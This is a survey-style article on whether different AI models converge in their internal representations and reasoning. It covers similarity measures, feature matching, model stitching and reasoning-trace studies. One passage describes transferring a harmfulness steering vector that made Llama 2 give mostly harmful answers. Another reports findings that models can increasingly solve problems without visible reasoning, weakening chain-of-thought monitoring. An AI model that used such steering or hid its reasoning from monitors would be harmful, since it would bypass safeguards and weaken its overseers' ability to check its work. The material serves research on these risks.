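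Width also inflates CKA when two models do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a simple case where the two models' features are partly correlated. Even if the true CKA is 0.25, the measured value approaches 1 as the models get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed.

Deeper models tend to score higher by chance, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best chance score will tend to be higher for the deeper models. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of two imaginary models with random numbers, the best CKA was higher with 128 layers than with 2.

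Their correction, null calibration, finds out how high a score can get by chance:

1. Calculate the similarity score s with the inputs correctly paired. If the study reports the best pair of layers, s is the score of that pair.
2. Shuffle one model's inputs, so that the picture of a bridge might be paired with a caption about a composer, and calculate the score again. For a best-layer score, use the same shuffle for every layer and again take the best pair.
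3. Repeat the shuffle 200 to 500 times. Find the threshold c that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c

If the threshold is 0.80, a CKA of 0.85 gives a calibrated score of only (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.25. Shuffling leaves each model's own activations unchanged, so the method needs no assumption about how evenly those activations are spread.

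Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of pictures and captions, using 204 pairs of vision and language models. They measured how strongly each similarity score was correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without self-similarity | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
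| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the trend in CKA and other global measures disappeared, while the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap hardly changed. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are close to each other.

After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA, which measures global likeness, and neighbour overlap. Calibration removed most of the evidence that global likeness grows with capability, but it barely affected the main result of Huh and colleagues, which relied on neighbours.

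### Comparing language models with each other

Two language models should have more in common than a language model and a vision model, because they process the same kind of input. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five models of about a billion parameters, each trained on a single language. The models came from different research groups and differed in design, vocabulary and training data. The CKA between their last layers averaged 0.71 on sentences with the same meaning and 0.18 when the sentences were shuffled. All ten pairs of models scored higher on the matched sentences.

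Setting the shuffled average of 0.18 as the zero point turns 0.71 into (0.71 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or about 0.65. That is a substantial global likeness between models trained on different languages. In a family of smaller models, the average CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

The choice of measure may also matter less between language models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares language models from different families by which words each one treats as similar. It uses a version of CKA corrected for chance and a corrected overlap of ten nearest neighbours. Both measures rank the likeness between families in the same order across layers and model sizes. The split that Gröger and colleagues found between global and local measures may therefore come partly from comparing language with vision.

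### Which inputs are related, and how closely

Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are most similar to each other. CKA differs in two ways, because it covers all pairs of inputs, including distant ones, and takes into account how similar each pair is. Either difference could explain why only nearest-neighbour overlap kept its trend. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate their effects in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*

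You et al. needed a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores exact distances. They used a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input to every other, directly or through other inputs. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calibrated it by shuffling. All the pairs scored above chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size. They conclude that models also converge on global structure, when that structure is measured only by which inputs are related.

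Next, they required the distances to match as well. Each shared link or shared neighbour counted in full only if it had the same relative length in both models. Otherwise its weight was:

weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

Here D₁ and D₂ are the distances in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. A smaller τ makes the test stricter:

| τ | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
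|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

In the last row, distances that differ by even 10% get almost no credit, so that row doesn't show that the models' distances have almost nothing in common. The first two rows are roughly consistent with distances that typically differ by 10% to 20%. Whether that is a large difference depends on how much distances vary within each model, and in wide models they often vary little. The more telling result is that the trend with model size flattened as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees.

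You and colleagues therefore agree with Gröger and colleagues that models converge more on which inputs are related than on exact distances. They disagree about whether this convergence is only local. The spanning tree doesn't fully settle this disagreement, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the example with six words, the trees of models A and B share three of their five links (cat–dog, bus–train and apple–pear). The other two links, which connect the groups, differ. High tree overlap can therefore come largely from close neighbours, which may be why it had a correlation of 0.97 with nearest-neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs.

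### Why neighbours might match when distances don't

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a thing by adding vectors for its attributes. A cat might be roughly "animal" plus "pet" plus "furry". Things that share many attributes, such as cats and dogs, would then be close together in any model that represents those attributes. But one model might give "animal" a longer vector than another, so the distances would differ.

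To test this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. These dictionary vectors are called features, and ideally each one stands for a recognisable attribute. The dictionaries had 16,384 features, and the autoencoders for text models used 32 of them for each activation vector. If models are alike because they share attributes, two models should match better when compared by their features than by their raw activations.

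Bangachev and colleagues used captioned photographs to compare 30 sets of representations from language, text-embedding, vision and combined models. Nearest-neighbour overlap was usually higher for the features, especially between models that process different kinds of input. Most of the exceptions were pairs that process the same kind, so the result is weaker evidence about two language models. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than today's largest models.

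Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the results to equal length also made every pair more alike. Some of the apparent difference between models is therefore a constant offset.

Likeness also depends on the inputs. Bangachev and colleagues tested language models and text-embedding models on common English words, and found that the models agreed more about the neighbours of frequent words. As words became rarer, the overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/√frequency, which is how the error in a statistical estimate usually depends on the amount of data. The trend remained when they used only words that every model treats as a single token, and when they used only nouns, verbs or adjectives separately. Two models may therefore represent "dog" similarly but differ more on a word that is rare in their training data.

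Bangachev and colleagues agree that models can share neighbours without sharing a global geometry, but they doubt that random features explain why wider models get higher scores. They argue that real activations are highly structured, and that a wider model can keep its attribute vectors closer to right angles, which reduces interference between attributes. Its representations might then really be more like those of other models. The features they extracted from wider models did have angles closer to 90 degrees. But the shuffling correction uses the models' real activations, so it doesn't depend on the features being random. Any real likeness due to width should remain after the correction, and most of the trend in CKA did not. Their objection therefore weakens the random-features explanation more than the correction.

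### Matching individual features

If models build their representations from the same attributes, it should be possible to match those representations piece by piece. In an early example from 2023, described by Huh and colleagues, Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta Neurons" that respond to the same visual pattern across a range of vision models.

Researchers now tend to compare language models by matching the features of sparse autoencoders, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. But the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares pairs of autoencoders trained on the same model and data, differing only in those weights. The researchers matched the features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. The pairs fell into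 two groups. Some features had a close counterpart, while others were "orphans" whose partners were largely unrelated to them.

Only 30% of the features matched between autoencoders trained on the same model, Llama 3 8B. Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable, so each autoencoder had missed some of the model's features. If a comparison of two different models finds that 30% of their features match, the other 70% might therefore reflect real differences between the models or features that one autoencoder happened to miss. Match rates from different studies are also hard to compare, because smaller models and smaller dictionaries tend to give higher rates.

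Bangachev and colleagues matched features across different models in a similar way and compared the result with shuffled inputs. The correlation between matched features was thousands of standard deviations above the shuffled average. This rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show what share of the features match. *SharedSAE* (2026) avoids the matching problem by using a single dictionary for several language models.

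### Exchanging parts between models

A more practical test of likeness is to put part of one model into another and see whether the result still works. In model stitching, researchers take the first k layers of model f and the later layers of model g, and join them with a simple connecting layer h:

stitched model = f₁ → … → fₖ → h → gₖ₊₁ → … → gₘ

Training updates only h while the original layers stay fixed. If the stitched model performs well, the later layers of g can use the output of f's early layers after h transforms it.

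Most of the stitching results that Huh and colleagues review are several years old and involve vision models. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the two together could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

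Some methods connect models without training a layer between them. Also in 2022, Moschella and colleagues described each input by its similarities to other inputs instead of by its raw activations. Those similarities were much the same in different models, so an encoder trained on English could work with a decoder trained on French.

Translating between two models' representations without paired examples is harder still, because software would have to work out which vector in one model corresponds to which in the other from their overall arrangement alone. Huh and colleagues suggest that convergence makes this possible, and that it may explain why earlier systems could learn to translate between languages, or between types of image, without matched pairs. Shared neighbours would not be enough. In models A and B, for example, the animals, vehicles and fruit are three equally tight pairs, so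 we can't tell from the neighbours which pair in A matches which in B. Successful translation without paired examples would therefore be evidence that the models' overall arrangements are alike.

Researchers have also moved steering vectors from one language model to another. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a particular concept. To find one for happiness, researchers can give the model contrasting prompts, such as "Pretend you're happy" and "Pretend you're sad", and average the differences between the resulting activations. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes makes its answers sound happier.

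Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, transferred steering vectors for 11 concepts among Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To translate a vector, they fitted a linear map T that brings the first model's activations as close as possible to the second's on the same texts:

T = the matrix that minimises ‖(activations of model 2) − (activations of model 1) · T‖

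The translated vectors worked about as well as native ones. Without steering, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to the test requests. With either its own harmfulness vector or the one translated from Qwen2, 96% of its answers were harmful. With a random matrix in place of T, the models chose each of two answers about half the time.

Huang and colleagues report only four failures, but in their published results the translated vector moved the model away from the concept in ten of 108 cases. The model's own vector had also failed in all ten, so the problem in those cases was with steering itself.

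This success is weaker evidence of likeness than it seems, because the researchers fitted the map on the same contrasting texts that defined the concept. A steering vector is usually the average difference between the activations for those texts, so a linear map that turns the first model's activations for each text into the second's will also turn the first model's steering vector into the second's. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a linear map can fit a smaller number of texts perfectly even if the two models have nothing in common.

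Huang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they fitted the map on texts about one concept and used it to transfer another. The map carried over only partly. The transferred vectors still moved the models in the right direction in most cases, but failures rose from 10 to 22 out of 108. The effect was often weaker as well. Depending on the pair of models, transferred vectors for harmfulness made 88% to 98% of answers harmful with the original maps, but 32% to 94% with maps fitted on other concepts.

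## Do models that represent text alike also reason alike?

Two models can represent a set of questions in the same way and still answer them by different steps. To test how far models that represent problems alike also reason alike, Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems to 16 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took 200 problems from each of four tests: GSM8K (multi-step mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene).

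Most of the analysis covers the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They therefore compared how models represent a problem, and perhaps how they begin to work on it, but not their written reasoning.

### Hard problems and easy problems

Usama and Chang counted a problem as hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it, and as easy if at least ten did. The average CKA between two models was 0.897 on the 201 hard problems and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. The gap in CKA was about the same when they added the two largest models. They had expected the opposite because, under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models converge on an accurate picture of the world and so should be most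 alike on the problems they get right.

The result depended on the subject. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science and by 0.084 on misconceptions, but by only 0.007 on everyday scenes. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar ones, whereas there are many ways to reason about a science question. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. The explanation also depends on activations at the end of the prompt reflecting a method that the model has mostly not yet carried out.

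Much of the overall gap may come from mixing subjects. Within the four subjects, the gap averages only about 0.02, compared with 0.067 across all problems. Every model is likely to represent a mathematics problem differently from an everyday scene, and this shared distinction raises CKA. If the hard and easy sets contain different mixtures of subjects, their CKA scores can differ even if difficulty has no effect.

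Small samples also inflate the scores. In the idealised case from the previous section, two unrelated models of width 2,048 would have an expected CKA of about 0.91 on 201 problems and 0.90 on 224. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the true chance level is lower, but Usama and Chang did not use null calibration to estimate it. Without knowing the chance level, we can't tell from scores of 0.897 and 0.830 how alike the models are.

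The direction of the gap is more credible than its size. The researchers give the same figures for five neighbours and for ten, and chance would give an overlap of 5% at most in either case. The gap also appeared in four base models, where CKA was 0.962 on 173 problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on 100 that all of them solved. Because there were fewer easy problems, inflation should have raised CKA more on those than on the hard ones. Still, the pattern is clear in only two of the four subjects.

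To explain it, Usama and Chang propose that models spread their attention more evenly over hard problems, which would make their activations depend less on what is particular to each model. They measured the spread by entropy, −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ, where aᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. In six models, entropy correlated with "difficulty" at between −0.41 and −0.48. Taken literally, attention was spread less evenly over harder problems, so the result fits the explanation only if "difficulty" here stands for the number of models that solved the problem. Prompt length could also produce the correlation, since attention spread evenly over 200 tokens has a higher entropy than over 50 (5.3 compared with 3.9).

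Untrained models can also get high similarity scores. With random weights, the 14 models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. Their neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the likeness comes from the models' shared design and that training makes them less alike.

Another possible reason is that random layers roughly preserve which prompts contain the same words. Two untrained models would then both place similarly worded prompts close together, without representing what the problems mean. Training might replace this likeness with one based on meaning. If so, the drop from 0.864 to 0.612 doesn't measure how much the trained models have learned in common. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* found that likeness rose with more training text, but its models read different languages, so shared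 words could add much less to their likeness.

Despite these problems, the results still show that similar representations do not guarantee similar performance. The 14 models shared far more neighbours than chance would produce, yet their accuracy ranged from 24.5% to 70.9%. When two models gave different answers, their CKA was 0.951, compared with 0.906 when they gave the same answer. Different sample sizes may explain that gap, but the models could clearly disagree even when their representations were similar.

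### Before and after correctness becomes readable

Usama and Chang also trained probes to predict from a layer's activations whether the model would answer correctly. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe did better than chance. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the difference exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer.

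Small samples raise CKA, so they can't explain the low score in the later layers. But the later layers also prepare the next token, which at the end of a prompt is the first word of the reply. Qiu and colleagues found that models differ a good deal in their opening phrases. If one model is about to write "To" and another "Let's", their last layers may differ even if the same calculation follows. Usama and Chang also cite evidence that changes in activations can affect CKA without changing a model's behaviour.

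Their figures are also hard to reconcile. They report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is consistent with 0.274 only if most of the drop comes in the very late layers. Some loss of similarity near the output is plausible, since late layers were also harder to exchange in earlier stitching experiments. But that loss could come from differences in wording as well as differences in reasoning.

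### Shared information that models may not use

In a third test, Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model's activations to predict which problems that model would get right, then used it to predict a second model's results. The probe was correct 66% of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). The researchers don't explain how they applied the probe to models whose vectors differ in length from the first model's.

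To test whether models use this information, they removed it from the activations and counted how many correct answers changed. Only 1.5% did, but this test used just the five problems that all 14 models had solved, so 1.5% is about one of 70 answers. They then tested eight models on problems that at least ten of the 14 had solved. On average, 5.5% of answers changed, with a range of 3% to 7%.

Usama and Chang infer that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. However, the probe may detect how hard a problem is, or which test it comes from. This information would help predict whether a model will succeed, but using it is not a step in solving the problem, so removing it should change few answers. The models may still share the information they do use, such as the quantities in a mathematics problem, and the experiment did not remove that.

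So high CKA at the end of a prompt is poor evidence that two models reason alike. The study doesn't show that they reason differently either, because none of its tests traces the steps from problem to answer.

### The steps that models write down

Written reasoning shows those steps more directly, though imperfectly. For *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 15 models' solutions to 100 mathematics problems. GPT-5 sorted the 410,991 sentences into eight categories, seven of which come from Alan Schoenfeld's studies of people solving problems aloud. Its labels matched human labels for 86% of a sample of 7,067 sentences.

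The table gives the percentage of each model's text in the five main categories. The first four rows are reasoning models, which write at length before answering, and the last two are models that answer directly:

| Model | Analysing | Planning | Carrying out | Exploring | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8 | 5.7 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 24.5 | 6.3 | 35.7 | 14.0 | 11.1 |
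| Phi-4-Reasoning | 27.8 | 6.4 | 37.5 | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 25.6 | 7.8 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 13.0 | 6.8 | 65.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Phi-4 | 15.7 | 6.7 | 64.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 |

Reasoning models from different companies divide their text among the eight categories in much the same way. Moving about 4% of the text from Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning to other categories would give it the same profile as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-32B's profiles with reasoning on and off to match, about 33% of the text would have to move. Whether a model reasons at length therefore affects its profile far more than which company made it.

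The order was similar too. Reading, analysis and planning were most common near the start, calculation in the middle, and checking towards the end. Some of this order is unavoidable, since a model can't check a calculation before doing it. Looping back was more distinctive of the reasoning models, which often moved from exploring an idea to checking it or commenting on their progress, and then back to exploring, while the other models mostly went straight on to the calculation.

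*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) finds a similar contrast on 100 varied tasks, comparing five reasoning models with five ordinary ones. Both groups gave similar shares of their text to setting up the problem and drawing deductions, but the reasoning models backtracked and expressed uncertainty more often. All five reasoning models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, however, so we would expect them to resemble one another.

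The same problem affects a larger comparison, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) had 16 models solve 10,597 problems and used GPT-4.1 to look for 28 elements of reasoning, such as staying consistent, working forward from known facts, and backtracking. The order of the elements by frequency was almost the same across models, with a correlation of 0.92. But at least seven of the 16 models were either DeepSeek-R1 or distilled from it.

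The elements also rank in a similar order for people. Li, Kargupta and colleagues recorded volunteers thinking aloud on 30 problems that 15 of the models also solved. The published averages for people and models have a rank correlation of about 0.84. Much of the shared ranking may therefore reflect what the problems require of any solver, as the researchers suggest for the elements most closely linked to success.

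The two large studies seem to disagree about how models begin reasoning. Li, Fan and colleagues found that analysis and planning were concentrated near the start. Li, Kargupta and colleagues found that models most often began by working forward from the given facts, while successful solutions tended to pick out the relevant facts first. Some of this disagreement may come from the studies' categories, since a first inference from the facts could count as either analysis or working forward.

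### Checking and backtracking

The evidence so far is mixed on whether checking and backtracking play the same role in all models, as one might expect if the models reasoned alike. On the 30 problems that people also solved, Li, Kargupta and colleagues found that checking steps made up a 71% smaller share of models' reasoning when they answered incorrectly than when they answered correctly.

Models can backtrack more when they fail. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Incorrect attempts contained more revisions than correct ones, and more of those revisions came in late bursts. The same difference appeared in 11 other combinations of model and dataset, so late bursts of backtracking may be a common sign of failure across models.

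Comparisons between two models are harder to interpret. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared 105 matched cases in which Llama3-8B answered wrongly and Qwen3-14B correctly. Their reasoning differed significantly in length and in how densely they checked and backtracked, but not in how many of the problem's clauses they mentioned. Because only Llama failed in these cases, we can't tell whether the differences come from the model or from the failure. In Llama's failed attempts, checking was associated with repetition and an early final answer, so frequent checking doesn't necessarily indicate careful reasoning.

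### Choosing the same method

Two models may both plan, calculate and check their work but solve a problem in different ways. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) distinguishes variety in wording, notation and layout from variety in approach. Two correct solutions take different approaches if they use different mathematical tools (such as algebra and geometry), set the problem up differently, or view it from a different perspective.

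Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a good example. A child has two red cubes, three blue and four green, and builds a tower of eight. How many different towers are possible? One solution considers each colour of the leftover cube in turn:

280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260

Another puts the leftover cube on top. Each tower of eight then corresponds to exactly one tower of nine, so it is enough to count those:

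9! / (2! · 3! · 4!) = 1,260

In one of its solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the correspondence with towers of nine. GPT-5.4 started with all 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracted those with too many of one colour. Yang and colleagues put that solution in the same family as counting by the colour of the leftover cube. As with the Clock and the Pizza, whether two methods count as the same depends on the level of detail at which we compare them.

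The researchers gave 80 competition problems to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. For comparison, they collected 217 human methods, about 2.7 per problem, from an online community of problem solvers. Every model answered at least 95% of the problems correctly when asked for one solution. When asked for several methods, Gemini produced 184 valid ones, DeepSeek 152, GPT 151 and Claude 110. Together, they also found 50 methods that were not on the human list. The comparison favors people, because the human list pools many people's solutions while each model had one attempt per problem. But even after three attempts on a subset of 20 problems, the best model found only 39 of 55 human methods.

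These totals put a lower limit on how many methods two models share, though they don't measure how often the two would choose the same method first. Every valid method was either one of the 217 on the human list or one of the 50 new ones, so Gemini and DeepSeek must have had at least 184 + 152 − 267 = 69 methods in common.

Some of that overlap is inevitable, because most problems have only a few known solutions. Two solvers who each picked at random from the human methods would choose the same one on at least 80/217, or 37%, of problems. They would agree more often if some methods were more obvious than others. As with a shared wrong answer, researchers would need to know how often unrelated solvers choose a shared method before they could use it to show that two models reason alike.

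### Why similar text can hide different computation

Two models may write out the same method in the same words and still use different internal steps. A model may have worked out the answer before it starts to write, so that its written reasoning describes steps it didn't use.

Fluent reasoning can also hide a failure. Li, Kargupta and colleagues scored the logical coherence of each solution from 0 to 2 and adjusted the scores for length. People averaged 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong, a difference of 0.79. For models, the difference was only 0.18. Models may write consistent text by default, even when the process that produced the answer has gone wrong.

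But a model sometimes needs its written reasoning to reach an answer. Suppose a model can't multiply two long numbers in a single pass through its layers. It can write down partial products, which become part of its input, and then use them to calculate the total. If two models depend on the same partial products, they share at least those intermediate steps, even if they compute them differently.

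Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the text. Li, Kargupta and colleagues describe cutting the reasoning short to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model didn't need the rest. They also suggest changing individual steps, such as the result of a check, to see which ones affect the answer. If two models write similar reasoning and respond to the same changes in the same way, that is better evidence of shared steps than similar text alone.

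The most capable models now need written reasoning less. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated. One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

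A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, covers a wider range of tasks. It estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. That length is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra was also much better than earlier models at tasks with several sequential steps, such as following a chain of look-ups. So if two models this capable write the same solution to a five-minute problem, either could have found the answer before writing the first line.

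## Is the likeness shared statistics or shared thinking?

Two models can produce similar text through different computation, so similar text alone doesn't show whether they share statistics (the same regularities in text) or thinking (the same internal steps). To find out, we need cases where the two explanations predict different things. Both could be true, since a model might learn the steps from the regularities. The explanations conflict only if "shared statistics" means that the models share nothing but regularities.

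### What each claim predicts

Suppose two models both answer "the euro" when asked which currency people use in the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The first model works out "France" in an early layer and retrieves France's currency in a later one. The second has only learned that "Eiffel Tower" and "euro" often appear in the same passages. If researchers replaced the first model's activations for "France" with those for "Japan", it should answer "the yen". The same replacement shouldn't make the second model answer "the yen", because its answer doesn't pass through "France".

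The two claims also differ on mistakes, unfamiliar problems and training text:

| Test | Models share only statistics | Models share steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Match where the training text is misleading or thin | Also match where a shared step fails, even if the wrong answer appears in no text |
| Problems unlike the training data | Answers drift apart | Answers stay alike, including wrong ones |
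| Changing an internal feature | Effects need not match | The same change has the same effect |
| Different training text | Likeness falls as the regularities diverge | Likeness survives if both texts call for the same steps |

Most of the evidence so far doesn't show whether models share statistics or thinking. Models often choose the same wrong option, but they would do so in either case if that option looked plausible. Steering vectors also transferred between models, but making an answer sound happier doesn't show which steps led to it.

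### What could make models alike

Shared training data is the most obvious cause of the likeness. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also share Wikipedia and collections of books.

Nearly all language models also share the objective of predicting the next token. Bangachev and colleagues cite evidence that models with similar objectives have more similar representations, and suggest that this is because an objective determines which attributes matter. Most models share the transformer architecture too. Huh and colleagues add that researchers favour designs that suit available hardware, so some of the likeness may reflect developers' circumstances more than anything about language.

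Similar post-training can make models' answers more alike in content, as the comparison of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 suggested. Training on another model's outputs can also pass on that model's habits directly. Likeness inherited this way is weak evidence of what independent models would learn.

Finally, models may be alike because a task has few workable solutions. Of the possible causes, this one most directly supports shared thinking, because models would arrive at the same method whatever text they learned it from. The other causes could produce either shared steps or only shared associations.

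### Why training might leave few solutions

Huh and colleagues argue that every training example and every task rules out some representations. A model that only sorts animals by size can place a wolf next to a large dog. If it must also predict which animals people keep at home, it needs to separate the two. Predicting text from the whole web involves a vast number of such tasks, so only a few representations should work well for all of them.

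Larger models should also be more alike. If there is a best representation, a large model is more likely to be able to express it, while two small models may learn different approximations. A large model could also fit the same data in many convoluted ways, but Huh and colleagues argue that training favours simple fits. This happens partly through explicit penalties such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, and partly without any penalty.

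*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives the argument from many tasks a mathematical basis. Its theorem suggests that models converge if their tasks together cover the structure underlying the data. Huh and colleagues had warned that limits on energy or computing power might push specialised systems towards shortcuts. The theorem suggests that such limits need not prevent convergence and may even help it by removing activity the tasks don't require.

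These arguments are about representations, not the steps that use them. There may also be more than one best representation, even for a model that performs every task perfectly.

### Likeness from how often things occur together

Huh and colleagues also derive one form that a common representation could take. They imagine a world made up of separate events, each of which a camera or a writer can record. Some events tend to happen close together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

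PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) )

If the words "thunder" and "lightning" each appear in 1% of short passages, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they appear together in 0.5%, their PMI is the natural log of 50, or about 3.9.

The derivation covers contrastive learners, models that train by telling pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such model gives a and b vectors whose inner product equals their PMI plus a constant:

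f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one description. Thunder and lightning then occur together equally often in pictures and in text, so a model trained on either learns the same similarities. Huh and colleagues illustrated this by arranging colours in two ways, first by how often the colours occurred together in small photographs, and then by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

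In this derivation, two models are alike because they encode the same table of co-occurrences, so the likeness is shared statistics and involves no reasoning. But the derivation requires a one-to-one match between events and records, which real data don't provide. For example, a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The derivation also doesn't cover token prediction, the objective language models are trained on.

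The idealised result also predicts more likeness than researchers have found. If every inner product were equal across the models up to a constant, all distances would match too, and the models' CKA would be 1. But after null calibration, most of the growth in likeness between vision and language models was in nearest neighbours.

### Changing the training data

Li, Vu and colleagues tested the effect of data by training pairs of small models with the same architecture and varying the share of training examples that both models saw, from none to all. Most of the models classified images, but some were language models trained on Shakespeare or on simple stories. For the language models, the researchers split a text collection into 80 equal blocks and assigned them to the two models. They repeated each comparison with ten pairs of image models or six pairs of language models.

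CKA generally rose with the overlap, both on data like the training set and on unfamiliar data. The exceptions were among the image generators, which the researchers thought might be too small to learn good representations. The models in each comparison had the same width, so the width effect that inflated earlier comparisons is unlikely to explain this trend.

However, two halves of Shakespeare have much the same statistics even if they share no sentences. The experiment therefore shows that training on the same examples makes models more alike than learning the same statistics alone would. Testing whether the likeness comes from shared statistics would require texts whose statistics differ.

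Li, Vu and colleagues also varied the task while keeping the images fixed. Each image contained a digit and a shape. At the lowest level of overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of which they had in common. At the highest, both learned shape, digit and colour together. CKA rose with the overlap, which supports the idea that shared tasks make models alike. But the number of possible labels also rose, from 8 or 10 to 800. Comparing two models that both learned only shapes would separate the effect of sharing a task from the effect of learning a more detailed one.

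The researchers calculated the mutual information between overlap in data or tasks and the CKA score, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the score. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both varied together. The task figure comes only from the digit-and-shape images, so it doesn't establish that tasks generally matter more than data.

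In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) changed the training text more drastically. They trained small language models on either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or BabyLM, a collection that includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. *Britannica* articles average over 1,000 words, and BabyLM entries about nine. Each comparison used the same architecture, training recipe and number of words, either 10 million or 37 million.

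The models' strengths depended on which collection they were trained on. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, the BabyLM models won all 20 comparisons, by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a test of tracking objects as they move between boxes, the *Britannica* models won 18 of 20. Vaira and colleagues suggest that long passages about a single subject may prepare models better for tracking, though they didn't identify a mechanism.

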